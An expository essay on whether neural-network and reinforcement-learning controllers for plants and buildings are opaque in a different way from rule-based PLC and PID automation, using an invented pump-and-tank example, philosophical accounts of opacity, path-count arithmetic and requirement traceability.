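# Whether learned controllers are opaque in a way that rule-based automation is not

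## Rule-based controllers, learned controllers and the meaning of opacity

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical process and sets the equipment that changes it. A household thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. Larger controllers run waterworks, chemical plants, power stations and the cooling of big buildings, mostly without a person approving each step. Most controllers are rule-based, meaning that people wrote their responses as conditions, formulas and sequences. In a small but growing number, called learned controllers, an algorithm fitted the responses to data, simulation or trial and error. It usually stored the result as the weights of a neural network, which are the many adjustable numbers in a long formula. For both kinds, engineers call the mapping from measurements to actions the controller's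 policy.

Many people think learned controllers are opaque in a way that rule-based ones are not. To judge that claim, we need some knowledge of how both kinds work and a definition of opacity precise enough to test.

### Rule-based control

The simplest rule-based element is the interlock, a condition that blocks or forces an action regardless of the rest of the program. An interlock can, for example, keep a pump from starting while its inlet valve is shut. Where a failure could injure people, plants often put such protections in separate equipment. The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa, for instance, sells a safety control station separate from the one that runs the ordinary control loops. The safety station detects abnormal plant states and meets level 3 of the four safety integrity levels in the international standard IEC 61508.

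A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that repeatedly works through a list of conditions. In each cycle, it reads its inputs, runs its program from top to bottom and writes its outputs, typically many times a second. Above the PLCs there is usually supervisory software that holds schedules and setpoints (target values). *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) reviews these layers for heating and cooling plant. A typical schedule in the review heats rooms to 21 °C from 7 am to 10 pm and to about 16 °C the rest of the time.

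Many quantities need a graded response instead of an on-off one, and for these the standard tool is a fixed formula called proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which Yokogawa traces to a 1922 proposal by Nicolas Minorsky. The controller computes the error *e*, the gap between setpoint and measurement, and sets the valve or motor to

```
u = Kp · e  +  Ki · (sum of e over time)  +  Kd · (rate of change of e)
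```

In a PID controller, the proportional term reacts to the present error, the integral term removes an offset that persists, and the derivative term damps fast swings. PID controllers remain the most widely used in industry, according to Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, because they are simple, robust and cheap. People wrote the formula, but the three gains (Kp, Ki and Kd) come from tests on the plant and published tuning rules, and engineers often have to retune them when the plant changes. So even conventional control contains some fitted numbers, and some cases fall between conventional and learned control, such as tables of settings filled in by an optimiser.

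A small invented example makes the comparison easier to follow. A pump fills a tank. It starts when the level falls below 2.0 m, stops when the level rises above 4.0 m, and never runs while the pressure on its suction side is under 0.5 bar, because a pump starved of water can destroy itself. The whole program fits in a few lines:

```
IF    suction < 0.5  THEN pump := OFF
ELSIF level < 2.0    THEN pump := ON
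ELSIF level > 4.0    THEN pump := OFF
```

If none of the conditions holds, the pump stays as it was, so the program's only memory is the pump's current state.

### How a learned controller is made

Some learned controllers imitate. Engineers collect recorded pairs of measurements and operators' actions, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the actions. The other main route, and the more common one in the literature on plant control, is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *AI for the Operation of Critical Infrastructures*, a position paper for a European research project, give the usual formulation. At each time step *t* the learning program, called the agent, receives the state of its environment *s* and selects an action *a*. The environment moves to a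 new state and returns a reward *R(s, a)*. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected total:

```
maximise over policies:  E[ R(s1, a1) + R(s2, a2) + … + R(sH, aH) ]
```

where *H* is the number of steps and *E* stands for the average over whatever chance brings.

People still write the reward for a learned controller, and a carelessly written one produces bad behaviour. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) built a learned controller for the chilled-water valves that cool hotel rooms. Their reward falls when a room is more than half a degree from its target, when energy use passes a threshold, and when the valve moves a long way or is wide open. They deliberately gave no bonus for using less energy than the threshold. With such a bonus, a policy could have earned reward by keeping the valve shut while the rooms grew hot.

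The trials nearly always take place in a simulator. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) explains why in the case of data-centre cooling: learning can take thousands of practice runs, each covering a simulated year of operation, and on a live site every poor choice would waste energy and reduce comfort. The simulator may encode known physics or may itself be learned. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes an industrial method in which engineers collect two years of plant history, a deep-learning program turns it into a simulator, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains in the simulator until it has a usable policy. In simulations of distillation and similar processes, about 30 rounds of learning were enough. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues work for Yokogawa, which sells the method, and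 for its subsidiary KBC.

A learned simulator introduces its own errors. Ali and colleagues built their first one from the hotel's operating records, where open valves coincided with hot rooms because the existing controls opened the valves when rooms were hot. For some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling effect of opening the valve. They added physical corrections and later dropped the simulator in favour of learning each night from recorded operation.

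When the policy performs well enough, engineers copy its weights to a computer at the site and usually switch off learning. The controller is then a fixed function that gives the same output for the same measurements until someone installs new weights. Ali and colleagues report that the few learned building controllers deployed outside simulation typically had frozen weights, which their makers occasionally replaced after retraining elsewhere, although trade articles often describe reinforcement learning as continuous adaptation.

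For the invented tank, the learned version takes three inputs: level, suction pressure and hour of day. It has one hidden layer of 16 units and one output:

```
h_j    = max(0, w_j1 · level + w_j2 · suction + w_j3 · hour + c_j)     for j = 1 … 16
output = v_1 · h_1 + … + v_16 · h_16 + d
```

The pump runs when the output is above zero. Each hidden unit has three weights and a constant, which makes 64 numbers, and the output adds 16 weights and one more constant, for 81 parameters in all. The training algorithm sets these numbers in a simulator, with this reward at each step:

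```
reward = − (electricity price × energy used)
         − A × (metres below 2.0)
         − B × (1 if the pump runs with suction under 0.5 bar, otherwise 0)
```

The designer chooses the weights A and B. The reward has no term for the 4.0 m limit because unnecessary pumping already adds to the electricity cost. If electricity is cheap at night, training will probably produce a policy that fills the tank before dawn and lets it drain through the expensive evening, which the three-line program cannot do. The limits of 2.0 m and 0.5 bar appear in the reward, but neither has to appear among the 81 parameters. If A is small compared with the price of electricity, the best-scoring policy may let the level fall below 2.0 m on evenings when electricity is expensive.

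### Where learned controllers run in 2025 and 2026

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four ways to use a learned policy in building control. The policy can adjust the gains of a PID loop, replace the loop, work with a controller that plans ahead using a model of the building, or choose the setpoints that ordinary loops then follow. Only a policy that replaces the loop moves a valve with no conventional formula in between.

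Chemical plants provide the clearest cases of learned controllers acting directly on equipment. At an ENEOS Materials plant in Japan, a policy trained with Yokogawa's Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) algorithm operates two valves on a distillation column. After a 35-day trial in early 2022, the companies ran the policy for almost a year before the plant formally adopted it (Yokogawa, 2023). Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes it as part of everyday operation. Donepudi and colleagues put the steam saving at about 40 per cent. That figure compares the policy with manual control, because operators had previously run that part of the column by hand, and it doesn't show how the policy compares with a well-tuned conventional controller.

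A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several coordinated agents directly control acid gas removal there, which strips gases such as hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant, then connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. Cook (2025), in the trade magazine *Turbomachinery*, reports that the agents cut the use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) by 10 to 15 per cent and of electricity by about 5 per cent. These figures, too, come from the companies involved.

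Yokogawa now sells learned control of this kind as a standard function of CENTUM, its main control system. The version that includes it, announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), went on sale in November 2026. Donepudi and colleagues had described the policy as running on a separate station connected to the control system. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an automatically written news summary, the policy now runs inside the field controller, as a block that operators monitor on their usual screens much as they would a PID loop. It is too early to know how many plants will switch the function on.

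In buildings, the learned component is less often in direct control of the equipment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments from 2022 on the cooling systems of two commercial sites, with energy savings of 9 per cent at a university campus and 13 per cent at a mixed-use complex. The policy chose twelve values at a time, some of them setpoints and others on-off commands. Conventional controllers tracked the setpoints, and the written operating sequence took over whenever the policy had no safe action available. The hotel system of Ali and colleagues is more restricted. In late 2026 it was running on 104 units in shadow mode, computing and logging valve positions while the existing controls continued to move the valves. Any command would have to pass through fixed limits with no learned parameters before reaching a valve. One of these limits caps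 each change at ten percentage points per five-minute cycle.

There is less public evidence of learned cooling in data centres than their reputation for it suggests. The economics survey does not count Google's well-known data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that the controller used it rather than a predictive model. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment, and mentions performance that degraded in the field as conditions changed. Much of the comparison with rule-based control is done in simulation. In *LC-Opt* (2025), for instance, a benchmark for liquid cooling, a learned policy kept temperatures in the ideal range more consistently than a controller following Guideline 36, a set of control sequences published by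 the American engineering society ASHRAE.

Learned controllers are at an earlier stage in other infrastructure. Researchers have used models of the treatment process to train controllers for the blowers that aerate wastewater. Mussi and colleagues set out a research programme that uses simulated networks to study power grids, railways and air traffic. Much of the work is aimed at systems that assist human operators.

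None of these sources gives a reliable count of how many learned controllers drive actuators directly. Electronic Design's *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026) says that letting a learned agent do so is "rarely acceptable" where safety is critical, and that most real installations are hybrids. It lists tuning PID gains as one of the most practical uses, because the PID loop still controls the equipment and existing safety certificates remain valid. Most of the published cases fit this description. ENEOS and Fadhili are exceptions, though Fadhili also has a conventional safety layer around the learned controller. A learned controller that is hard to understand is therefore usually one component of a mostly rule-based system.

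### What opacity means

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity in 2009 as a relation between a process and a person, rather than a property of the process alone, as everyday speech suggests. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge of it. It is essentially opaque if the person, given their nature, could not know them all. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, calls this the earliest and most frequently cited definition. Greif adds that people differ in how much they already know and in what they want from the system, so different elements are relevant to different people. Greif also reads "essential" modestly, taking opacity to be essential to the extent that a person has no realistic means of overcoming their limits.

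Opacity, on this understanding, is a given person's inability to know what they need to know about a system for a given purpose. It is contingent if more effort, access or better engineering would remove it, and essential if no effort available to human beings would. The tank controller has at least five such people around it:

- The operator watches the tank from a control room and needs to know whether the pump is behaving normally and when to take over by hand.
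- The maintenance engineer replaces sensors and changes settings, and needs to know what else a change will affect.
- The vendor supplied the controller, often to many sites, and needs to know enough to find faults and correct them.
- The assessor works for a regulator, an insurer or the owner, and needs grounds for believing, before the pump goes into service, that it will never run with suction under 0.5 bar.
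- The investigator arrives after the pump has burnt out and needs to know what happened, why, and what would prevent a repeat.

A network of 81 numbers could be clear enough for the operator, who mainly wants to see the level stay within its usual band, but far too unclear for the assessor. The same is true of a PLC program, since an operator who has never seen its three lines of code may still run the tank well for years.

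The sociologist Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems: secrecy by companies and states, people's lack of the technical skill to read code, and the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they work. The first two also affect rule-based controllers. A vendor can lock a PLC program behind a password, and a manager who cannot read PLC code would not understand the program even with the password. Evidence that people do not understand a learned controller therefore proves little about learning until secrecy and lack of skill are ruled out.

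In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel asks what can still be unclear about a system to capable people with full access to it. Creel distinguishes three levels of knowledge: the algorithm, or general rule that turns inputs into outputs; how the code carries out that rule; and what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware with particular data. In the tank example, the algorithm is "fill when low, stop when full, protect the pump." Knowing the code includes knowing that the suction test must come before the level test, because otherwise the pump would start on a low tank even with no water at its inlet. Knowing a run might include knowing that the level sensor was stuck at 3.1 m at 4:10 one morning.

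Understanding a program at one level does not guarantee understanding it at another, even when people wrote it by hand, as some of Creel's cases show. Climate models accumulate local fixes that work but have no principled basis, until even their developers cannot say exactly what algorithm the whole program carries out. Cosmologists found coding errors in standard software only when they ran the same calculation through two packages and compared the answers. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a telescope's electronics and corrupt its data, and reading the code would not reveal the error.

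Neural networks show the gap between levels especially clearly. Humphreys had suggested that a process becomes transparent if a person could, in principle, slow it down and examine each step. Creel objects that checking a long enough program would take more than a lifetime, and that a person who follows every step may still be unable to say how the steps together produce the result. A person can trace a smaller network by hand. One decision of the learned tank controller takes 64 multiplications, some additions and 17 comparisons with zero (one for each hidden unit and one for the output). This would take perhaps a quarter of an hour with a calculator. The engineer would then know that the pump will run and have every intermediate number, but might have no idea why this combination of level, pressure and hour leads to pumping, or what would happen an hour later. Creel also points out that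 a learning system involves two algorithms, the one that learns and the one that learning produces. A person can therefore fail to see why the network gives this output for this input (inference-opacity) or how the training data produced these parameters (training-opacity).

The argument that learned controllers are opaque in a new way rests on four claimed differences:

1. Engineers can trace the behaviour of rule-based code back to a written requirement, whereas no one designed the individual responses of a learned policy.
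2. Engineers can divide rule-based code into parts that they understand separately and then together, whereas the weights of a network do not divide into parts with separate jobs.
3. An update to rule-based code changes the lines that someone edited and little else, whereas retraining a network can shift its behaviour anywhere.
4. After an accident, investigators can work out which part of a rule-based program acted and why it was written that way, whereas with a learned policy they can establish what it did but not the reason.

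## When an opacity is new in kind and when it is only greater

All four claimed differences could be real, and learned controllers might still be opaque only in the way that a long program is more opaque than a short one. To show that their opacity is new in kind, the argument needs three steps:

1. The opacity of rule-based code is contingent. Enough reading, access and good engineering would remove it.
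2. The opacity of a learned controller is essential. No effort available to human beings would remove it.
3. An opacity that effort can remove differs in kind from one that it cannot, so learned controllers have introduced a new kind.

Many researchers in explainable AI take the first two steps for granted. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, describe a "received view" in the field that neural networks are opaque by nature, whereas decision trees, linear models and systems of rules are transparent. They object, much as Greif does, that whether a system is opaque depends on who wants to understand it and for what purpose. A molecular biologist who wants to know how a mutation leads to a disease may learn as little from a decision tree as from a neural network, because neither describes the mechanism.

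The meaning of "no effort" also matters. Boge and Grünke (2020), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, consider a being that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, a mind that could calculate everything. It could work through every line of a program and, given the data and the starting weights, every step of a network's training, because people wrote the training algorithm in full. So neither is opaque to every possible mind. The claim that learned controllers are essentially opaque can only be about human limits, and those limits apply to long programs too.

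### Whether effort makes written rules clear

The main reason to doubt that effort always clears up written code is arithmetical. A path is one complete route through a program, fixed by which way each condition turns out. When two-way conditions follow one another, each doubles the number of paths. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, a paper about the programs scientists rely on, estimate that typical code has one such condition every ten lines. A program of *M* lines then has about

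```
paths = 2^(M/10)
```

A 300-line program with 30 successive branches has 2^30, or about 10^9, paths. Testing them all at one per second would take 34 years. (Symons and Horner round 2^30 to about 10^8, which is ten times too low; the correct figure strengthens their point.) A 1,000-line program that branches at the same rate has about 10^30 paths, too many to test in the lifetime of the universe.

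Making tests a thousand times faster lets testers cover only ten more branches, or about 100 more lines, in the same time. At a million tests a second, the 300-line program would take 18 minutes and the 1,000-line program about 40 million billion years. Symons and Horner add that an automatic testing program is itself software that someone has to test. They also deny that testers can check a sample of paths and infer the rest, as a factory does with bolts, since nothing guarantees that software errors follow a suitable statistical pattern. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, extend the point to soak testing, in which engineers run a system for a long time and record its failures, because even a long run exercises only a tiny share of the paths.

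People can know a program in ways other than testing its paths. In model checking, for example, an algorithm tests whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies stated properties. If testing paths were the only way, most sizable rule-based controllers would be essentially opaque, and the argument that learned controllers are opaque in a new way would fail at its first step. Symons and Horner replied in 2014 that model checking helps only if the software matches the model, and that establishing the match generally takes about as long as testing every path. In 2019 they granted that model checking has had impressive practical results and that small systems can be verified. They ruled out a method that works for all software, but said that probably no working researcher in verification expects to find one.

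The makers of a controller need a method that works for their own program, not for all software, and they can write that program to be easy to check. Symons and Horner themselves give the example of a pacemaker, whose designers deliberately keep the number of paths through the software very low because an untested path could set off a dangerous heart rhythm.

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, accepts that checking every path in a large program is impossible but argues that it is unnecessary in well-structured software. Large programs become opaque when their developers fail to divide them into manageable components, so the opacity depends on how people built the program rather than its size.

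The way a program is structured can greatly reduce the number of paths through it. A program that tests 30 two-way conditions in succession has over a billion paths. If the programmer arranges the same conditions in a single chain, where the program tests each one only when all the earlier ones have failed, there are only 31 paths. If the programmer instead divides them among ten modules of three successive conditions each, every module has eight paths, so a tester has 80 to examine. This requires each module's behaviour to depend only on its declared inputs, and someone must also check that the modules fit together.

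An assessor can also use a program's structure to answer a single important question without any counting. Suppose that the last instruction to set the pump's output in a 10,000-line program switches the pump off whenever suction reads under 0.5 bar. An assessor who confirms that nothing later in the cycle changes that output knows the program will not command the pump to run when suction reads under 0.5 bar, whatever the other 9,999 lines do. The assessor still does not know everything else the program might do.

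Newman cites a study of defects in one large, long-lived software system as evidence that structure matters in practice. Defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects within one component, and were six to eight times more likely to persist from one release to the next. These figures measure how hard the defects were to repair, which is an indirect sign of how well people understood the code, and they come from a single system. Boge and Grünke describe a case where effort seems to have made complex software easier to understand. The simulation software for ATLAS, a particle detector at CERN, includes about 250,000 lines of specialised code, and no one person is likely ever to review every step. Physicists nevertheless understand a good deal of it, because they divide the work, test the components separately and together, and have written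 about 70,000 lines of commentary.

Given Newman's reply, the first step holds for well-structured programs and for questions that their structure isolates. A tangled program's opacity is contingent, since someone could have written it better or could rewrite it now, but an engineer who has to understand it tonight may be unable to, however much they read. And no one can fully know what a large program, tangled or not, would do in every circumstance.

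### What makes a learned system opaque

The second step is the claim that effort cannot remove the opacity of learned systems. To judge it, we need to know what causes that opacity. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) proposes adding one property of neural networks to a small model that everyone agrees is transparent, and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. Removing a property from a network would be less informative, because the network might stay opaque for other reasons even if that property contributed to its opacity.

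Søgaard's transparent models include small decision trees, which are nested if-else rules that an algorithm derives from data, and naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each input as separate evidence and weights it by counting cases. Søgaard applies the test separately to inference-opacity (why the model gave this output for this input) and training-opacity (how the data produced these parameters).

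| Property added to a small transparent model | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuous values instead of yes-or-no ones | No | No |
| Nonlinear responses | No | No |
| Internal variables with no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Training in small batches, with a result that depends on their order | No | Yes |

Size alone makes a system inference-opaque, because nobody can keep track of thousands or millions of nested if-else statements. People often blame the obscurity of networks on continuous values, nonlinearity and internal variables, but each has everyday examples that are easy to understand. A rule about people over a certain height uses continuous values. Income tax is nonlinear, since a higher rate starts at a threshold. Physicists routinely use mass as an internal variable that stands for volume times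 density, and a hidden unit that combines two inputs is no harder to grasp.

Søgaard argues that order-dependent training makes even a two-parameter network training-opaque, because thousands of examples may have adjusted each parameter in an order that nobody recorded. This history does not affect inference-opacity, however. Training usually starts from random weights, and there is a minute chance that those weights would exactly match the ones another network reached by training. The two networks would then be identical, and so equally hard to read.

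These results come from Søgaard's judgement of when a model stops being clear, not from experiments with readers. Søgaard also leaves open whether size is the only source of inference-opacity, although he found no small model in the literature that has it. Still, the result for size undermines the second step of the argument. A rule-based control program is a set of if-else statements, and if a million such statements derived by an algorithm are opaque, a million typed by people are just as opaque.

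Newman would object that people do not write a million rules as one undivided tree. *Stop comparing spells*, a 2026 defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, supports this objection by distinguishing methods that break down into understandable steps from those whose results emerge from the whole. A genome-wide association study, which searches the genome for variants linked to a disease, involves enormous calculations, but a teacher can explain its logic step by step. A deep network, on this account, has no clean intermediate results to explain. The two positions are compatible if size causes inference-opacity only where a system does not divide into parts. How far learned controllers can be divided is then an empirical question, which the fact that they are learned does not settle.

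### The tank network as a test case

The network that runs the pump in the tank example has only 81 parameters, so with some effort an engineer can chart its behaviour. This takes 24 charts, one for each hour, with level along one axis, suction along the other and a colour wherever the pump would run. At 100 steps along each axis, an ordinary computer can do the 240,000 calculations almost at once. The charts show when the policy starts the pump, how that point changes through the night and how far the level would have to rise before the pump stopped.

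A chart could miss a thin sliver of bad behaviour between two of its points. For this network, the engineer can rule that out exactly. Each hidden unit is inactive on one side of a flat surface in the three-dimensional space of inputs and active on the other. Sixteen flat surfaces divide that space into at most

```
1 + 16 + 120 + 560 = 697 regions
```

and within each region the output is a simple weighted sum of level, suction and hour, plus a constant. To learn whether the pump can ever run with suction under 0.5 bar, the engineer has a computer find the highest output in the relevant part of each region, which is a routine calculation. If none is above zero, the pump never runs under that condition within the range of inputs checked. That would be a proof, and it involves far fewer cases than the billion paths of a 300-line program with 30 successive branches. An assessor could reasonably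 find the learned controller easier to approve.

The network therefore passes Søgaard's test. It has continuous values, nonlinear units and internal variables that nobody named, yet people can see what it does with modest effort. The same methods soon fail as networks grow. A chart of twelve inputs at 100 steps each would need 10^24 points, and a network with twelve inputs and one layer of 256 hidden units can have more than 10^20 regions. The number of paths through written code grows in a similar way. In both cases, there are too many combinations for people to examine, and learning is not the cause.

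The charts do not explain why training produced the exact starting levels it did. If the pump starts at 2.6 m at three in the morning, an engineer can see that it does and that starting then is cheap, but cannot tell by inspection why the level is 2.6 m instead of 2.5 m. Making the network smaller would not help, as Søgaard's two-parameter case shows.

### How the network learned and what it learned

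The history of training is therefore the more promising place to look for a new kind of opacity. Boge and Grünke reached a similar view by comparing simulations with neural networks in particle physics. They argue that simulations are opaque because they are complex, but that scientists adjust them by hand and can record why. A network adjusts its own weights without such guidance, over perhaps tens of thousands of rounds, and its final weights do not reveal the steps. They call this opacity "different in kind" from that of simulations, though they hold that Laplace's being could overcome both. They mean that it has a different cause and a different remedy. Documentation and testing help with complexity, whereas opacity from training calls for research on the learning process.

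Engineers can try to remedy this opacity by saving the data, the starting weights and the order of the examples, and then replaying the training. But a reader may learn very little from even a complete record. By Søgaard's count, training a network with *n* parameters on *m* batches involves at least *m* × *n*² interactions, which would be about 66 million for the tank network with 10,000 batches.

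Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that full access was never the main difficulty. They study learning opacity, which is broader than training-opacity and covers any failure to understand how the weights develop during training. In the usual method, each weight changes at every step by the rule

```
new weight = old weight − ε × (slope of the error with respect to that weight)
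```

where ε is a small number that sets the step size. The slope depends on the current values of all the weights, so every weight affects how the others change, and the changes then alter the slope. Stein and Raidl identify this feedback as one of three sources of learning opacity. The others are sensitivity to how the designer sets the starting weights and sensitivity to the training data, including its order.

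In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, a network failed to settle on any solution with one method of choosing the starting weights but succeeded with another. In a second, researchers imperceptibly altered a single training image, and the trained network changed its answers on 16 of 30 test images. Even experts with complete access could not have predicted such effects without running the training. Stein and Raidl suggest that some of this opacity may be irreducible, since a learning process without these features would be a different process.

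"May" is the right word, because something hard to predict is not necessarily impossible to understand. Stein and Raidl themselves propose describing training at a coarser level, as scientists do with other complex systems, and researchers have already looked for regularities of that sort. Boge and Grünke report an experiment on small networks in which training had a short phase of fitting the answers, then a much longer one of discarding unneeded detail about the inputs. A finding like that can explain how training tends to go, but not why the pump starts at 2.6 m.

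It also matters who needs the explanation. Stein and Raidl write about the learning process, but most learned controllers in plants and buildings run with frozen weights. The tank's operator and the assessor want to know what the installed network does, and for that they can ignore how it was trained. An engineer about to retrain the network, or an investigator asking why it learned a bad response, must also understand the training.

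Boge later made the bolder claim that only deep networks have a second kind of opacity, which concerns what a network has learned rather than how it changes in response to data. Søgaard replies that people commonly describe other learning methods as inference-opaque too, so Boge must mean something subtly different for his claim to be true. Søgaard also lists several other algorithms that are large, use internal variables without assigned meanings and learn incrementally. One of them, the online random forest, builds many decision trees as data arrive, and small versions are easy to read.

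Boge's earlier paper with Grünke gives a further reason for doubt. It discusses a closely related opacity, in which a network finds a pattern in its data but nobody knows what produces it, and concludes that this is an old problem in science. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the lines in hydrogen's spectrum, which physicists could not explain until quantum theory arrived decades later. Conventional control has smaller examples, such as an engineer finding by trial that a certain gain keeps a PID loop steady without knowing which property of the plant makes it work.

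Effort can reduce this opacity as well. Boge and Grünke describe physicists who trained a network to distinguish signs of a hypothetical particle from ordinary collisions, then removed information about mass from the data. In one version of the task, the network's performance fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on mass. The method worked well partly because the physicists already knew which quantities to try. For the tank, an engineer could hold the hour constant and see whether the pump's behaviour changes. A controller with hundreds of correlated measurements would be much harder to investigate, but the difficulty would again grow with size.

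### Understanding a system that nobody designed in detail

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, rejects the second step. Kroll argues that no software is wholly inscrutable, because people can always understand it through its design or through measurement. Studying the design shows what people built the system to do, how they built it and why they chose that approach over others. Measurement covers the system's inputs and outputs and their effects in the world. When a system stays obscure, Kroll argues, the people who control it have chosen to leave it so, perhaps by keeping poor records or withholding them. Aircraft systems are very complex, yet their makers still give firm guarantees about safety.

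Much of this applies directly to learned controllers. People chose the tank network's inputs, its 16 hidden units, the simulator, and the reward weights A and B. They also decided that the network performed well enough to run a real pump. They can document their reason for each decision, and a reviewer can challenge it. Kroll describes safety engineers as starting with invariants, which are properties that must always hold. Engineers can require an invariant of a learned controller as readily as of a written one.

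Understanding through design explains why the policy tends to pump when electricity is cheap, because someone wrote the price into the reward. It doesn't explain individual responses such as the start at 2.6 m, because nobody chose that number. Somebody did choose the 2.0 m in the written program, even if that person has since left and the reason is lost. Kroll nearly concedes this point when he writes that people too often apply learning techniques to data without considering what the result should capture, and that such techniques are generally hard to understand at the level of mechanism. But he calls the resulting barrier illusory, since careful experiments and new data could overcome it, and he describes using inadequate technology as malpractice.

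That answer addresses responsibility better than understanding. An owner who installs a learned controller without good grounds for trusting it is at fault, and cannot use the network's opacity as an excuse. But even a careful owner can have a controller whose individual responses nobody chose. The owner has to rely on measuring those responses, which can be done exhaustively for the tank network but only partially for a large one. Kroll accepts that audits of inputs and outputs are never guaranteed to uncover a system's mechanism.

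How much this matters depends on the purpose. *Transparency as design publicity*, a 2020 paper that builds on Kroll, argues for explanations that let the public judge whether the use of an algorithm is justified. The algorithm's goals and evidence of its performance may be enough for that. An assessor also doesn't need to know the reason for each response if there is proof that the dangerous ones never occur. An investigator who has to explain a single response may need more than either design or measurement can provide.

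### Two questions for each claimed difference

The argument for novelty treats the opacity of learned controllers as a single thing, but its parts have different causes and respond differently to effort. Each of the four claimed differences therefore needs its own answer to two questions:

- Would more effort, access or better engineering remove the opacity, and for which of the people around the controller?
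- Does the opacity come from learning or from size?

Søgaard's test suggests a way to tell whether size causes the difficulty. A researcher could shrink a learned controller to the size of the tank network, and enlarge a written program until it has as many conditions as a working network has weights. If the difficulty disappears from the small network and appears in the large program, size is the cause and the difference is one of degree. The difference is one of kind only if the difficulty remains in the smallest learned controller, is absent from even the largest written program, and resists efforts to remove it.

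## Tracing behaviour to a stated requirement

A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do, and people can check the system against it. Traceability means that engineers have recorded links, in both directions, between each requirement and the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The first claimed difference is that rule-based code has such links, while the individual responses of a learned policy do not.

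For the three-line tank program, a complete trace record fits in a small table:

| Requirement | Rule | Test |
|---|---|---|
| R1. The pump must not run while suction is under 0.5 bar. | `IF suction < 0.5 THEN pump := OFF` | Pump on, level 1.5 m, suction 0.4 bar: the pump stops. |
| R2. The pump must start when the level falls below 2.0 m, unless R1 forbids it. | `ELSIF level < 2.0 THEN pump := ON` | Pump off, level 1.9 m, suction 1.0 bar: the pump starts. |
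| R3. The pump must stop when the level rises above 4.0 m. | `ELSIF level > 4.0 THEN pump := OFF` | Pump on, level 4.1 m, suction 1.0 bar: the pump stops. |

The test for R1 uses a low level so that it also checks that the suction rule takes priority over the level rule.

### Links in both directions

An engineer can follow the links forward, from requirement to code to test, to find requirements that were not built or tested, or backward, from code to requirement, to find code that nobody asked for. One reason NASA gives for two-way links in its software handbook is that they help ensure developers build only what is required.

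Aviation has some of the strictest traceability rules. Developers of airborne software in Europe and the United States normally follow a standard called DO-178C, which grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. The more critical the software, the further its requirements must be traced through development. Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2015), in the research seminar report *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, explain that the standard's previous edition could require links from requirements to the design, the source code and even the compiled code.

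DO-178C combines these links with a measurement called structural coverage. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code the tests exercised. If some code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose. Suppose an engineer commissioning the tank added this line at the end of the program and forgot to remove it:

```
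IF hour = 3 THEN pump := ON
```

The line would start the pump at three in the morning even with no water at its inlet. All three tests would pass if testers ran them at midday, but the coverage record would show that the instruction to start the pump never ran. A reviewer looking for the requirement behind that instruction would find none.

Even a complete record doesn't account for everything the program does. Between 2.0 m and 4.0 m, the pump keeps its previous state. This behaviour results from the absence of a rule, so no requirement describes it and no line of code produces it. A reviewer could follow every link in both directions without noticing it.

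### Trace records in practice

Few rule-based programs have records as good as the tank's, even where a regulator will inspect them. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined ten submissions that medical device manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They found nine widespread problems that made it harder for the agency to evaluate safety promptly. According to Cleland-Huang and colleagues, some of whom worked on that study, every manufacturer had made some attempt to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. Individual links and whole chains of links were missing, and other links were redundant or at the wrong level of detail. Often it was very hard to tell why a link was there.

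They also describe a later analysis, which compared seven projects in the car, aviation, medical and space industries with the guidelines for those industries and found similar problems. Ten submissions and seven projects are small samples, and neither study covers ordinary plant control. But these were safety-critical projects with official guidelines on traceability, and a waterworks whose PLC program no outsider will review has less reason to keep good records.

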